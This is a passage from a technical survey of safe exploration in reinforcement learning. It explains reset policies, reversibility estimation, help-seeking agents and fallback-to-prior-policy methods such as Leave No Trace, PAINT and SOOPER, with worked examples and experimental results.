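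A second theorem covers SageDynX, a version of the method that also optimizes reward. It stops exploring once the guaranteed reward of its best certified policy is close to the highest reward any plausible policy could achieve. Its final policy is then provably near-optimal over a finite horizon, provided the agent already has an accurate model of the dynamics inside the terminal safe set. Prajapat and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could use many fewer samples than SageDynX when the kernel is very smooth. The minimum number of samples any algorithm needs and the number SageDynX needs both grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ times a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, though the powers differ.

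They tested SageDynX in two simulations. In one, a drone with six state variables followed a heart-shaped path through aerodynamic disturbances. In the other, a racing car with four state variables followed a track. They compared SageDynX with two baselines, one that never updated its model and one that explored for the first 500 steps with the drone, or 1,000 with the car, before attempting the task. Over ten runs of each, SageDynX had about a tenth of the baselines' total tracking error, measured relative to a controller that knew the dynamics perfectly.

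### Random disturbances

A plan can guarantee its end point only if disturbances have a hard limit. Wind turbulence may have none, and then no plan is certain to end in the terminal safe set. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, therefore work with two probabilities. For a control setting $\theta$, such as a sequence of steering directions, they define

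$$s^\infty(\theta,T)=\inf_{t\le T}\Pr\big[X_\theta(t)\ \text{is safe}\big],\qquad r(\theta,T)=\Pr\big[X_\theta(T)\ \text{is in the reset region}\big].$$

The reset region contains the states from which some mechanism can restore the starting conditions. A safe run may end too far away to be reset, and an unsafe run may still end in the reset region, so the agent learns the probabilities of safety and reset separately. It tries a new setting only if the lower confidence bounds on these probabilities are at least $1-\varepsilon$ for safety and $1-\xi$ for reset. Among the settings that qualify, it tries the most uncertain one.

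This definition of safety limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each moment, but the probability of ever entering one can be much higher. If ten gusts during a flight each briefly push a different 5% of runs out of bounds, at least 95% of the runs are safe at every moment, yet half of them leave the safe region at some point.

The theorem requires at least one control setting known to be safe and one known to end in the reset region, and the distribution of states must vary smoothly with the setting and with time. With high probability, every setting the agent tries then meets both limits, and exploration ends after a finite number of iterations. In Brogat-Motte and colleagues' example of a sufficiently smooth system, the number of runs needed per setting grows with the cube of the number of iterations. Ignoring constants, 1,000 iterations would require about a billion runs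 per setting. Their experiment had 1,000 iterations but used 200 simulated runs to estimate each setting's probabilities.

In that experiment, a simulated vehicle flew through turbulence inside a square and had to finish near the centre. Over 1,000 randomly chosen settings, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.002 with no limits on risk and 0.70 with both $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ at 0.1. The latter is a typical error of more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strict limits had left most settings untried. This estimator's predictions fall towards zero far from its data, so these errors make the agent too cautious.

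### The cost of planning at every step

An agent that replans constantly must compute each plan quickly. SageMPC's slowest plan, made when it had 146 readings, took 259 milliseconds to compute, and a car at 10 metres per second travels 2.6 metres in that time. A late plan need not be dangerous, because the agent can treat the search as failed and continue with the last valid plan. But if plans are often late, the agent spends much of its time returning to safety instead of exploring.

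SageDynX computed a control sequence for the car in about 32 milliseconds. It saves time by checking each plan against a finite sample of plausible models, since no computer can check them all. The guarantee holds only if the sample is large enough, as with the sampled dynamics of Vignola and colleagues.

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) saves time in another way, by replacing the Gaussian process in SafeMPC with a faster approximation. The approximation has its own error bounds, so exploration still has a safety guarantee, with or without resets.

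### How far safe exploration can go

Even with unlimited computing time, an agent may be unable to certify everything that is safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) explain why in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They describe the agent's knowledge as an uncertain model, which assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of permitted state-action pairs that the agent can stay in forever, whichever of those next states occurs. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, and the zone can grow only if those data reduce the uncertainty outside it.

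A Lipschitz constant $L$ lets the agent use an observed transition to limit where the same action could lead from nearby states. Suppose the known safe states run from 0 to 2.5, and the agent has observed that an action takes it from state 1 to state 1.5. If $L=2$, the same action from state 1.4 must lead to within $2\times0.4=0.8$ of 1.5, which is between 0.7 and 2.3. That range is within the known safe states, so the agent can allow the action at 1.4, even if its earlier model put the next state as high as 3. If $L$ is overestimated as 4, the range becomes $-0.1$ to 3.1, and the agent still can't allow the action.

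The algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and removing from the model every next state that the data and the Lipschitz constant rule out. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. They reach an equilibrium when exploring the zone no longer improves the model, which is still too uncertain to allow a larger zone. The agent had no safety violations in three simulated systems, and the table shows how much of the largest zone possible under the true dynamics it found in each.

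| System | Lipschitz constant used | Iterations | Share of the largest zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass moved by pushing it) | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 9% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

On the double integrator, overestimating the Lipschitz constant by 10% did no lasting harm, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost at once. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But designers do not know the true value, and exploration may work just as well, or better, below it.

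The pendulum's 52% may be the actual size of the equilibrium, or the algorithm may have stopped before reaching it. Finding every next state that can be ruled out is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a simpler test that misses some. Even this test takes time proportional to $N^3M^3$ in the worst case, where $N$ is the number of state-action pairs and $M$ is the largest number of possible next states. Halving the grid spacing for two state variables and one action multiplies $N$ by 8, and so the time by at least 512. The method also assumes that the experimenters can start the system in any state.

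Some safe behaviour remains out of reach however good the model becomes. A motorcyclist approaching a ditch can stop before the edge at low speed or jump across at high speed, but will fall in at any speed in between. A rider who starts slowly and goes a little faster each time would have to pass through the unsafe speeds to get to the jump. Prajapat and colleagues therefore exclude such disconnected policies from their 2025 exploration theorem. Yang and colleagues likewise expect exploration to fill only the part of the feasible zone connected to its starting point. To explore another part, the designers would have to supply a second safe seed there.

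## Learning a reset policy alongside the task

To plan a return path, an agent needs a model of its motion with valid error bounds and a region where it can stay safe. A robot arm that pushes objects around a table often has neither, but it can practise returning just as it practises the task. Leave No Trace (Eysenbach et al., 2017) trains a second policy to undo what the task policy did. The agent then uses the second policy's value function to decide which actions the task policy may take.

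### Two policies and two rewards

The forward policy does the task and receives its usual reward. The reset policy tries to restore the starting conditions, and its reward is high in states where episodes normally begin. If the task is to push a puck to a goal, the forward reward depends mainly on the puck's distance from the goal, and the reset reward uses the puck's distance from its starting point instead. For a running robot, the reset reward is high when the robot is upright and close to where it started. Each policy can learn from the other's experience, because the algorithm can learn from actions that a different policy chose.

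The reset policy's value function, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, estimates the total reset reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then lets the reset policy take over. Training repeats three steps:

1. The forward policy proposes an action. If $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\min}$, the agent takes it, and the forward policy proposes another. If the value is below $Q_{\min}$, the agent makes an *early abort*: it does not take the action, and the reset policy takes control. Without an abort, the forward policy runs to the end of its episode.
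2. The reset policy runs for one episode.
3. If none of the last $N$ reset episodes ended in an acceptable starting state, the agent calls for a hard reset. Otherwise the forward policy starts again.

The method assumes that some policy can return to a starting state from at least one of the states with the highest task reward. A robot learning to crack eggs would violate this assumption, because it would need a new egg after every success.

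Early in training, the reset policy can return from only a few states, so aborts come soon after the forward policy starts. As the reset policy improves, its values rise in states further from the start, and the forward policy can go further before an abort.

### What the threshold measures

If the reset reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, then without discounting $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that the reset will succeed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reset that is certain to succeed but takes 50 steps has a value of about 0.61. Discounting therefore makes $Q_{\text{reset}}$ underestimate the chance of getting back, which errs on the side of caution, whereas it makes a critic that predicts failure underestimate the danger.

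In the continuous control experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the values run from 0 to 100. Their default threshold was 10. If the reset policy earns nothing for $k$ steps and full reward from then on, the value is $100\times0.99^k$, which is above 10 as long as $k$ is at most 229.

A value of 10 can also come from a state where the reset policy earns 0.1 per step forever. Suppose a puck is stuck just out of the robot's reach, but close enough to its starting point that the reward is 0.3 per step. The state's value is then 30, so even with an accurate critic, the forward policy could push the puck there without triggering an abort. The reset would never count as successful, since that requires a reward above 0.7. With a threshold of 80, the reward would have to be at least 0.8 per step to avoid an abort,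 so this state would trigger one.

### One decision under three rules

A single network's estimate may be badly wrong in a state the agent has never visited, so Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of value functions and compare three rules for combining them. The optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below $Q_{\min}$. The "realist" rule aborts if the mean is below $Q_{\min}$, and the pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate is.

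Suppose a robot is about to push a block towards the edge of a table, and five networks estimate the probability of a successful reset as 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.37.

| Threshold $Q_{\min}$ | Optimistic (highest, 0.60) | Realist (mean, 0.37) | Pessimistic (lowest, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Push | Push | Push |
| 0.3 | Push | Push | Abort |
| 0.4 | Push | Abort | Abort |
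| 0.7 | Abort | Abort | Abort |

The pessimistic rule becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If each network had an independent 5% chance of wrongly scoring a safe action below the threshold, an ensemble of five would block the action 23% of the time, and an ensemble of twenty 64%. The errors of real networks are correlated, so the effect is smaller.

In a grid world, with an ensemble of five networks, only the agent using the optimistic rule explored efficiently. Agents using the other two rules failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to hard resets or final performance. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the ensemble helps mostly by making estimates in new states less biased, whichever rule combines those estimates.

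### Fewer hard resets in simulation

The grid worlds contained squares that the agent could enter but not leave without a hard reset. In one grid world, the agent could finish the task at either of two goals, only one of which was reversible. The forward policy did not favor either goal, but early aborts kept the agent away from the irreversible one. Raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

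The larger experiments used five simulated robot tasks. In two of them, catching a ball in a cup and inserting a peg, the agent could undo anything it did. In the other three, a robot arm could knock a puck out of its workspace, and two running robots, the "cliff cheetah" and "cliff walker", could fall off a cliff. The comparison method was ordinary episodic training with a hard reset after every episode.

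On the puck task, Leave No Trace learned somewhat more slowly but eventually earned the same reward with half as many hard resets. On the cliff cheetah, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a much higher reward, probably because the agent spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

These comparisons combine the effect of early aborts with the savings from replacing routine resets. Ordinary training uses a hard reset after every episode, so a reset policy saves resets even when there is no danger. In the ball-and-cup task, where no accident is possible, Leave No Trace needed no hard resets. Changing only the threshold shows the effect of early aborts more clearly. On the puck task, raising $Q_{\min}$ to 80 cut hard resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward.

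Increasing the number of attempts $N$ also reduced the number of hard resets. With one attempt, the agent used 64% fewer hard resets on the puck task than ordinary training would have. With four attempts, the number fell by a further factor of 2.5, while the reward dropped by less than 25%. On the cliff cheetah, more attempts brought hard resets close to zero without changing the reward.

Extra reset attempts help when the agent could get back but its reset policy is unreliable. If the policy succeeds 70% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of an unnecessary hard reset is 30% with one attempt and 0.8% with four. When the agent is stuck, extra attempts only delay the hard reset. Allowing more attempts can therefore reduce the number of hard resets without making the agent any better at avoiding traps.

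Eysenbach and colleagues also varied the ensemble size from 1 to 50 networks on the puck task. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets. Beyond one network, adding more reduced hard resets slightly and left the reward unchanged.

### A curriculum for inserting a peg

In the peg task, the agent earned a reward only when the peg was in the hole, which random movements almost never achieve. Eysenbach and colleagues swapped the policies' roles, so the forward policy removed the peg and the reset policy put it back. Training started with the peg in the hole. At first the forward policy could move it only slightly before an early abort, which gave the reset policy an easy insertion to practise. As the reset policy improved, the aborts happened further from the hole, so the insertions became harder.

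The agent learned to insert the peg from outside the hole, and its hard resets levelled off after about a million steps. A comparison agent that practised only insertion, with the peg removed by hand after each episode, never improved.

### No theorem behind the aborts

All these reductions are empirical, and Eysenbach and colleagues do not prove a limit on how often the agent gets stuck. They acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

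The reset critic does have one advantage over a critic that predicts failure. The failure critic rates everything as safe until its data include a failure, whereas a reset critic with a reward of 1 for success has learned only zeros for places from which the agent has never returned. A zero means that the agent cannot get back, so it aborts. The advantage is weaker with neural networks, which extend what they have learned to nearby states. If a robot has retrieved a block hundreds of times from positions close to the edge of a table, the network may predict that it can retrieve the block from just beyond the edge too.

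Leave No Trace also treats every hard reset as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's $\delta$-safe policies, the method ignores damage that doesn't prevent the agent from returning, unless the designers penalise it separately.

All the tests were simulated, which made it easy to tell whether a reset had succeeded, because the simulator gives the exact position of everything. A real robot has to work this out from its sensors. The continuous experiments used five runs per setting, and the published figures are medians over only the runs that solved the task, though most settings had no failed runs.

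### Training for 100,000 steps without a reset

EARL, a benchmark by Sharma and colleagues, tests how well agents learn when a person intervenes only once every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The agent cannot ask for help in between. The table shows the final policies' success on three of the six simulated tasks, with 1 as the best possible score. "Forward-backward learning" alternates between a forward and a reset policy, as Leave No Trace does.

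| Training method | Placing a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward learning | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second policy that seeks new states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Curriculum of starting states | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learning, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reset policy was enough for the door task but did not help with the peg task, even though Sharma and colleagues provided a few demonstrations of inserting and removing the peg. This is consistent with the 2017 result, because Eysenbach and colleagues started training with the peg in the hole and let the agent trigger a hard reset. Without frequent resets, the agent in EARL drifted into parts of the environment far from both the start and the goal, and the peg got stuck around the box containing the hole.

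On the door task, ordinary learning produced a final policy that could not close the door, yet it earned more reward over the whole of training than forward-backward learning did, averaging 0.37 per step against 0.33. An agent keeps earning reward while it leaves the door closed, so reopening the door to practise lowers its reward during training even though it learns more.

Training without resets can also make policies more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started the mug task from random positions instead of the usual ones, performance fell by 37% for the agent trained with frequent resets, but by 14% with forward-backward learning and 2% with the curriculum. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) introduced a method with a better combined score on EARL than any earlier reset-free method.

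### Learning which actions are irreversible

Leave No Trace estimates whether its own reset policy can get the agent back, so the estimate depends on how good that policy is. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order in which events happen to estimate whether an action is reversible, without training a reset policy. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one in the agent's experience, breaking the vase is probably irreversible.

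They define the reversibility $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ as the probability that the agent returns to $s$ after taking action $a$ there, if it keeps following policy $\pi$. To estimate it, a neural network looks at pairs of observations from the same run and predicts which came first. Let $\psi_\pi(s',s)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen visit to $s$ comes after a randomly chosen visit to $s'$, in runs that contain both. Averaging over the states $s'$ to which the action can lead gives a score, and Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

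$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\psi_\pi(s',s)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\phi_\pi(s,a).$$

For example, if the score is 0.02, the agent's chance of returning is at most 0.04. So when the score is low, the current policy rarely undoes the action.

A high score doesn't prove that an action can be undone, which matters more for safety. Suppose every run starts on a ledge halfway down the crater wall. From there the rover climbs to the plateau one time in ten and otherwise slides to the bottom for good. From the plateau it always drives back to the ledge. The chance of undoing that drive by climbing back up is only 0.1. But every run that reaches the plateau visits the ledge both before and after it, so the drive scores 0.5, the same as a move the rover can always undo. A filter that blocks low-scoring actions would allow this drive.

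The theorem also applies only to the current policy, and another policy might be able to get back. A second result covers this case for policies that take every action with probability at least $\rho$. If some policy can undo an action within $K$ steps, the score is at least $\rho^K/2$. In Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push that takes 17 moves to undo. For an agent choosing at random between four directions, the score would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion to prove that no policy could undo a push within 17 moves, and no estimate from experience is that precise.

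In practice, the agent either receives a penalty for actions that look irreversible or rejects them and samples again. With the penalty, an agent learned to solve all of a set of 1,000 Sokoban levels, where one bad push can make a level impossible. Rejection worked well in two simpler tests:

- In a small world with a stone path across a lawn, the agent learned to reach its goal without ever stepping on the grass, though more slowly than an unrestricted agent.
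- A controller that moved at random, apart from rejecting irreversible-looking actions, balanced a pole seemingly indefinitely in episodes of up to 50,000 steps. Two standard learning agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

In both tests, the filter learned from runs of an agent acting at random. Training it this way on a real lawn would require letting a robot trample the grass first. The results also depend on the rejection threshold. If it is too low, irreversible actions get through, and if it is too high, the agent can't learn the task. Designers also want some irreversible actions, such as pushing a box onto its target.

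Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combine a reversibility estimate with a "rollback" that returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out badly. They report over 99.8% fewer falls in a small grid world with a cliff, and their tests show that most of the improvement comes from the rollback. But the rollback relies on the simulator to restore the previous state, which isn't possible for a real robot that has driven off a cliff.

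### Asking for help when stuck

An agent that waits for $N$ failed resets before asking for help wastes time when it is stuck, and asks unnecessarily when its reset policy is merely unskilled. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train a classifier to recognise irreversible states directly. Their method, PAINT, calls for a person when the classifier's estimate that the state is reversible falls below 0.5. (The help-seeking agent of Plaut and colleagues asks before it acts in unfamiliar states, whereas PAINT asks once it believes it is stuck.)

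The classifier learns from labels that the person provides at each reset. Once the agent enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so the person only has to find the first one. They check the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. For a run of 25,000 steps, this takes about 15 labels instead of 25,000.

PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid traps. Once the agent enters a state labelled irreversible, training replaces the reward at that step and every later one with a reward slightly below the task's minimum. Actions that lead to traps therefore end up with lower values than actions that don't.

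Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on the mug and peg tasks from EARL, but let the agents ask for resets. Over about 3 million steps, PAINT needed 80 resets on the mug task and 124 on the peg task, far fewer than Leave No Trace or an agent using Grinsztajn and colleagues' reversibility estimate. It asked for resets less often as training went on. Part of this advantage comes from the labels PAINT used, about 1,000 on the mug task and 2,100 on the peg task, which the other two methods didn't have.

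The accompanying theorem concerns reward. If the classifier's error is at most $\delta$ in every state, the learned policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards and $\epsilon$ is the extra penalty for traps. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of only 1%, the limit is at least 200. No policy can earn more than 100, so the theorem says nothing useful at these settings. It also doesn't limit how often the agent gets stuck while learning.

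Xie and colleagues point out that if traps first appear late in training, the classifier may label them as reversible by mistake, and the agent then goes a long time without asking for help. In one maze experiment, the agent learned faster when it moved at random after deciding that it was stuck, because this gave the classifier more examples of traps. PAINT was tested only in simulation, and on a real robot, random movements after an accident could make the damage worse.

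### Reset policies on real robots

By 2025, researchers were using learned reset policies on physical robots, though usually with human demonstrations to start from. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system for testing robot policies with little supervision. A person spends up to about two hours demonstrating how to restore the scene, and a large pretrained policy learns to imitate the demonstrations. The system requests human help when it detects a fault. Because the reset policy learns before the tests begin, the robot doesn't have to discover by chance how to restore the scene.

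Such policies still fail fairly often. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) trains robots on hard tasks by first learning the easier reverse of each task, then using that reverse policy to reset the scene. On four real tasks, involving a disk, a computer mouse, a test tube and a brush, the reset succeeded in 80% to 95% of cycles, with an average of 84.4%. People handled the rest, stepping in about once every six cycles. *ENPIRE* (2026) instead has an AI agent reset the scene by calling a series of ready-made movement skills.

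In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need not reset the scene at all. Restoring objects from every position in which a failure might leave them can be harder than the task itself, so a robot that can do it may already have most of the skill it is meant to learn. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible from the state of the table after each attempt. The robot then practises one of them, favouring those at which it has recently done badly.

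FIND raised the average success rate of a real robot arm on eight tasks from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. An object was out of the robot's reach in only two of those 30 cases. In the others, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position or wedged objects together, and its policy couldn't handle the result. A more skilful robot could have recovered from some of these, so whether a situation is irreversible depends partly on the robot's ability.

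FIND has a way back largely because its designers chose tasks that undo each other. The eight tasks form four opposing pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not extend to tasks that leave nothing useful to do next.

### When a learned reset does not help

*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reset in simulation for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, large pretrained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot put objects on plates and other receptacles, with no reset between tasks. When the simulator restored the scene only every 2,560 steps, the objects gradually scattered and some fell off the table, after which the robot could earn no reward.

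Training the robot to put objects back in a usable place, as Leave No Trace does, worked no better than the periodic resets alone. Wu and colleagues say this is because moving an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and because the robot can knock things off the table while practising it. They tested the reset policy without early aborts, so their experiment gives little evidence about whether aborts would have kept the objects within reach.

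A much simpler rule worked better, raising the success rate from 14% to 64%. After each task, a program reset the scene if any object had fallen or was out of reach. This rule used more resets, but it also did best when every method was limited to 1,000 resets. The program reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator, and Wu and colleagues leave a camera-based version to future work.

The arm's position also matters, and a robot can restore that without help. In CRONOS, returning the arm to its usual starting pose between tasks raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points with scene resets every 320 steps, and by 10 points with resets every 2,560. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports a similar result with a cheap home-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back. Its placing policy failed all five attempts when each began where the last had ended.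 Returning the arm to its starting pose removed this problem.

Telrandhe and Sharma also tested a rule based on Leave No Trace's limit on reset attempts. One scheduler kept the arm trying whichever task was possible and requested help only when the cube was out of reach. The other also requested help after two failures in a row. Over 51 minutes of robot time, the second scheduler made 0.29 requests per success, compared with 0.14 for the first, and saved no robot time.

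A limit on consecutive failures is useful only if failures are a sign that the robot is stuck, and in the logs they apparently weren't. After a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as for all attempts (28 out of 47). The evidence is thin because there were only five sessions, neither policy was still learning, and the differences between the schedulers were not statistically significant.

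## Falling back on a prior policy in high-dimensional problems

A learned reset policy is at its worst early in training, when the agent needs it most. Designers often have a simulator or recordings of an existing controller, and may be able to use them to produce a better starting policy, one that does the task slowly but stays within its cost budget. The agent can then explore with a second policy and switch back to the cautious one before it risks exceeding the budget.

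Wendl and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called SOOPER. They proved that a version that models the dynamics with Gaussian processes stays within its budget in every episode of training. They also ran SOOPER on camera images and on a real race car. The version that drove the car has the same structure but uses neural networks, and the guarantee does not cover it.

### What the cautious policy would still cost

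Wendl and colleagues call the cautious policy the prior policy, $\hat\pi$, a backup policy that can also do the task. To decide when to hand control to the prior, the agent has to estimate the cost the prior would incur from the current state. The agent doesn't know the dynamics exactly, so it has to allow for $\mathcal F_n$, the set of plausible models that fit the error bounds from every episode up to the $n$th. Before training, $\mathcal F_0$ represents what the designers already know, such as a simulator's predictions with a limit on their error.

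Ideally, the agent would use the highest cost the prior could incur under any model in $\mathcal F_n$. Finding that worst model means searching over functions, which is intractable. SOOPER uses the average model $\mu_n$ instead and adds a charge for the model's uncertainty $\sigma_n$ at every step:

$$Q_{c,n}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big]$$

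If $\lambda$ is large enough, this estimate is never below the worst-case cost. It is an ordinary value function, so the agent can train it like a safety critic. But the training doesn't require failures, because the estimate is high wherever the model's predictions are uncertain.

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.2$, and the average model predicts a further cost of 3 under the prior policy. If the uncertainty is 0.1 at every step, the uncertainty penalty adds $0.2\times0.1\times100=2$, so the estimate is 5. If more data reduce the uncertainty to 0.075, the estimate falls to 4.5.

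### The switching rule

Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost of the episode so far and $d$ the budget. The exploring policy may take its proposed action $a_t$ only if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

Otherwise the prior takes over. The factor $\gamma^t$ puts the future cost on the same scale as the cost already counted.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the discount is $\gamma^t=0.8$, which the agent reaches after about 22 steps if $\gamma=0.99$. With an estimate of 5, the left side is $6+0.8\times5=10$, which isn't below the budget, so the prior takes over. With an estimate of 4.5, the left side is 9.6 and the exploring policy continues. In this example, reducing the model's uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.075 is enough to permit an action that the agent would otherwise have to refuse.

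The estimate assumes that the exploring policy takes one action and the prior policy then acts for the rest of the episode. The exploring policy may therefore enter states that the prior would avoid, provided the prior can still finish the episode from there within the budget. The rule also counts the cost the agent has already incurred, so incurring little cost early in an episode leaves more room to explore later.

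The safety proof resembles the induction for model predictive control, with the prior policy in place of a planned path back. By assumption, the prior can complete the whole episode within budget. Each time the exploring policy acts, the test has already allowed for the cost of that action and of the prior taking over immediately afterwards. If the next proposal fails the test, the agent therefore switches to the prior. In the proof, the prior then keeps control until the episode ends, whereas the formula alone would let the exploring policy resume as soon as one of its proposals passed.

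### Practice runs that end at the switch

Between episodes, the exploring policy trains on runs simulated with the learned model, where it needn't be safe. But if it ignored the switching rule in simulation, it would learn routes it could never complete on the real system, because the prior policy would keep taking over.

SOOPER therefore ends a simulated run at the point where the switch would occur. The policy receives a final reward equal to the lowest total the prior policy could earn from that state under any plausible model. Suppose a simulated car has earned 4 points when its next action would trigger the switch, and the prior policy would earn at least 3 more from there. Without discounting, the run scores 7. If a wider path around the obstacle avoids the switch and scores 9, training favours the wider path.

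This turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, which any standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. If the simulated dynamics are right, the policy scores at least as high in the real system as in simulation, even with the interruptions. Wendl and colleagues also tried training without the early endings on a cart-pole task and a race-car task. That agent kept incurring high costs because its training gave no signal when it triggered the prior. With the early endings, the agent relied on the prior less and less.

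The agent must also collect data that make the cost estimate less pessimistic. An agent that only pursued reward might never visit a low-reward part of the track where a few measurements would show that a faster route is safe. SOOPER adds a reward bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty, so a single policy both pursues the task and expands what the rule allows. On the cart-pole task, a small bonus kept the agent within what it already knew, and a large one wasted early episodes on exploration.

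### The two theorems and their assumptions

The safety theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost is at most $d$ in every episode. The second theorem concerns regret over $N$ episodes, measured against the best policy that respects the budget. With the same probability, regret grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the information gain from about $N\log N$ observations. Both theorems rest on these assumptions:

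- Every transition includes independent Gaussian noise of constant variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants.
- The dynamics have a norm below a known bound $B$ for a known, bounded kernel. With a suitable multiplier $\beta_n$ for the error bounds, the true dynamics then lie in every $\mathcal F_n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- The prior policy, which includes some Gaussian randomness in its actions, respects the budget under every model in $\mathcal F_0$. From every state, it also costs no more than the best policy would.

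The regret analysis also assumes that the best policy stays strictly below the budget and spreads its choices over a range of actions. The main proofs assume that the reward and cost functions are known, though Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned ones.

The regret theorem assumes that the prior is as safe as the best policy everywhere, which the safety proof does not require. If the fastest route goes through a narrow gap where the prior would hit something, the switching rule keeps the car out of the gap however accurate its model becomes, because the prior could not safely take over there. SOOPER then converges to the best policy from which the prior can always finish within the safety budget.

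If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the bound on the average loss per episode would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. But $\Gamma$ grows with the data, and doubling $\Gamma$ multiplies the bound by about 11. $\Gamma$ must grow more slowly than the seventh root of $N$ for the bound to guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. Very smooth kernels meet this condition, but rougher ones may not.

The theorems also require a very large uncertainty charge:

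$$\lambda=\bar C\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{n_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the bound on the kernel, $n_s$ is the number of state variables, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, $\beta=2$ and noise of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.00002 at every step would then add nearly 12 to the cost estimate, exceeding the budget of 10. The agent would rely entirely on the prior policy until its model was almost perfect. Less noise makes $\lambda$ even larger, because the proof relies on noise to make different models harder to tell apart.

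Single episodes can exceed the limit, as with any budget on expected cost. In the example where the rule lets the exploring policy proceed, the expected total is at most 9.6. The remaining cost might be zero half the time and 9 the other half, and the episode would then end at either 6 or 13.2. Discounting weakens the limit further, because with $\gamma=0.99$, a collision 300 steps into an episode counts for only 5% of its cost.

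### Simulated robots, camera images and a race car

For the experiments, Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty $\sigma_n$. They treated $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter. On the cart-pole task, higher values kept the agent within the limit more reliably but reduced its reward. Each experiment began with a prior policy from one of the sources in the table and ran five times with different random seeds.

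| Test | Source of the prior policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | Training with different physics, such as another pole length | Within the limit throughout on all five; reward at least as good as any other method that stayed within it |
| Cart-pole from images | An image-based policy trained with different physics | Within the limit; near-optimal reward |
| Robot avoiding hazards on the way to a goal | 2 million recorded steps | Within the limit; better results than every comparison method |
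| Real race car | A simulator based on physical equations | Within the limit; about twice the prior's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded steps from the car itself | Within the limit; near-optimal reward |

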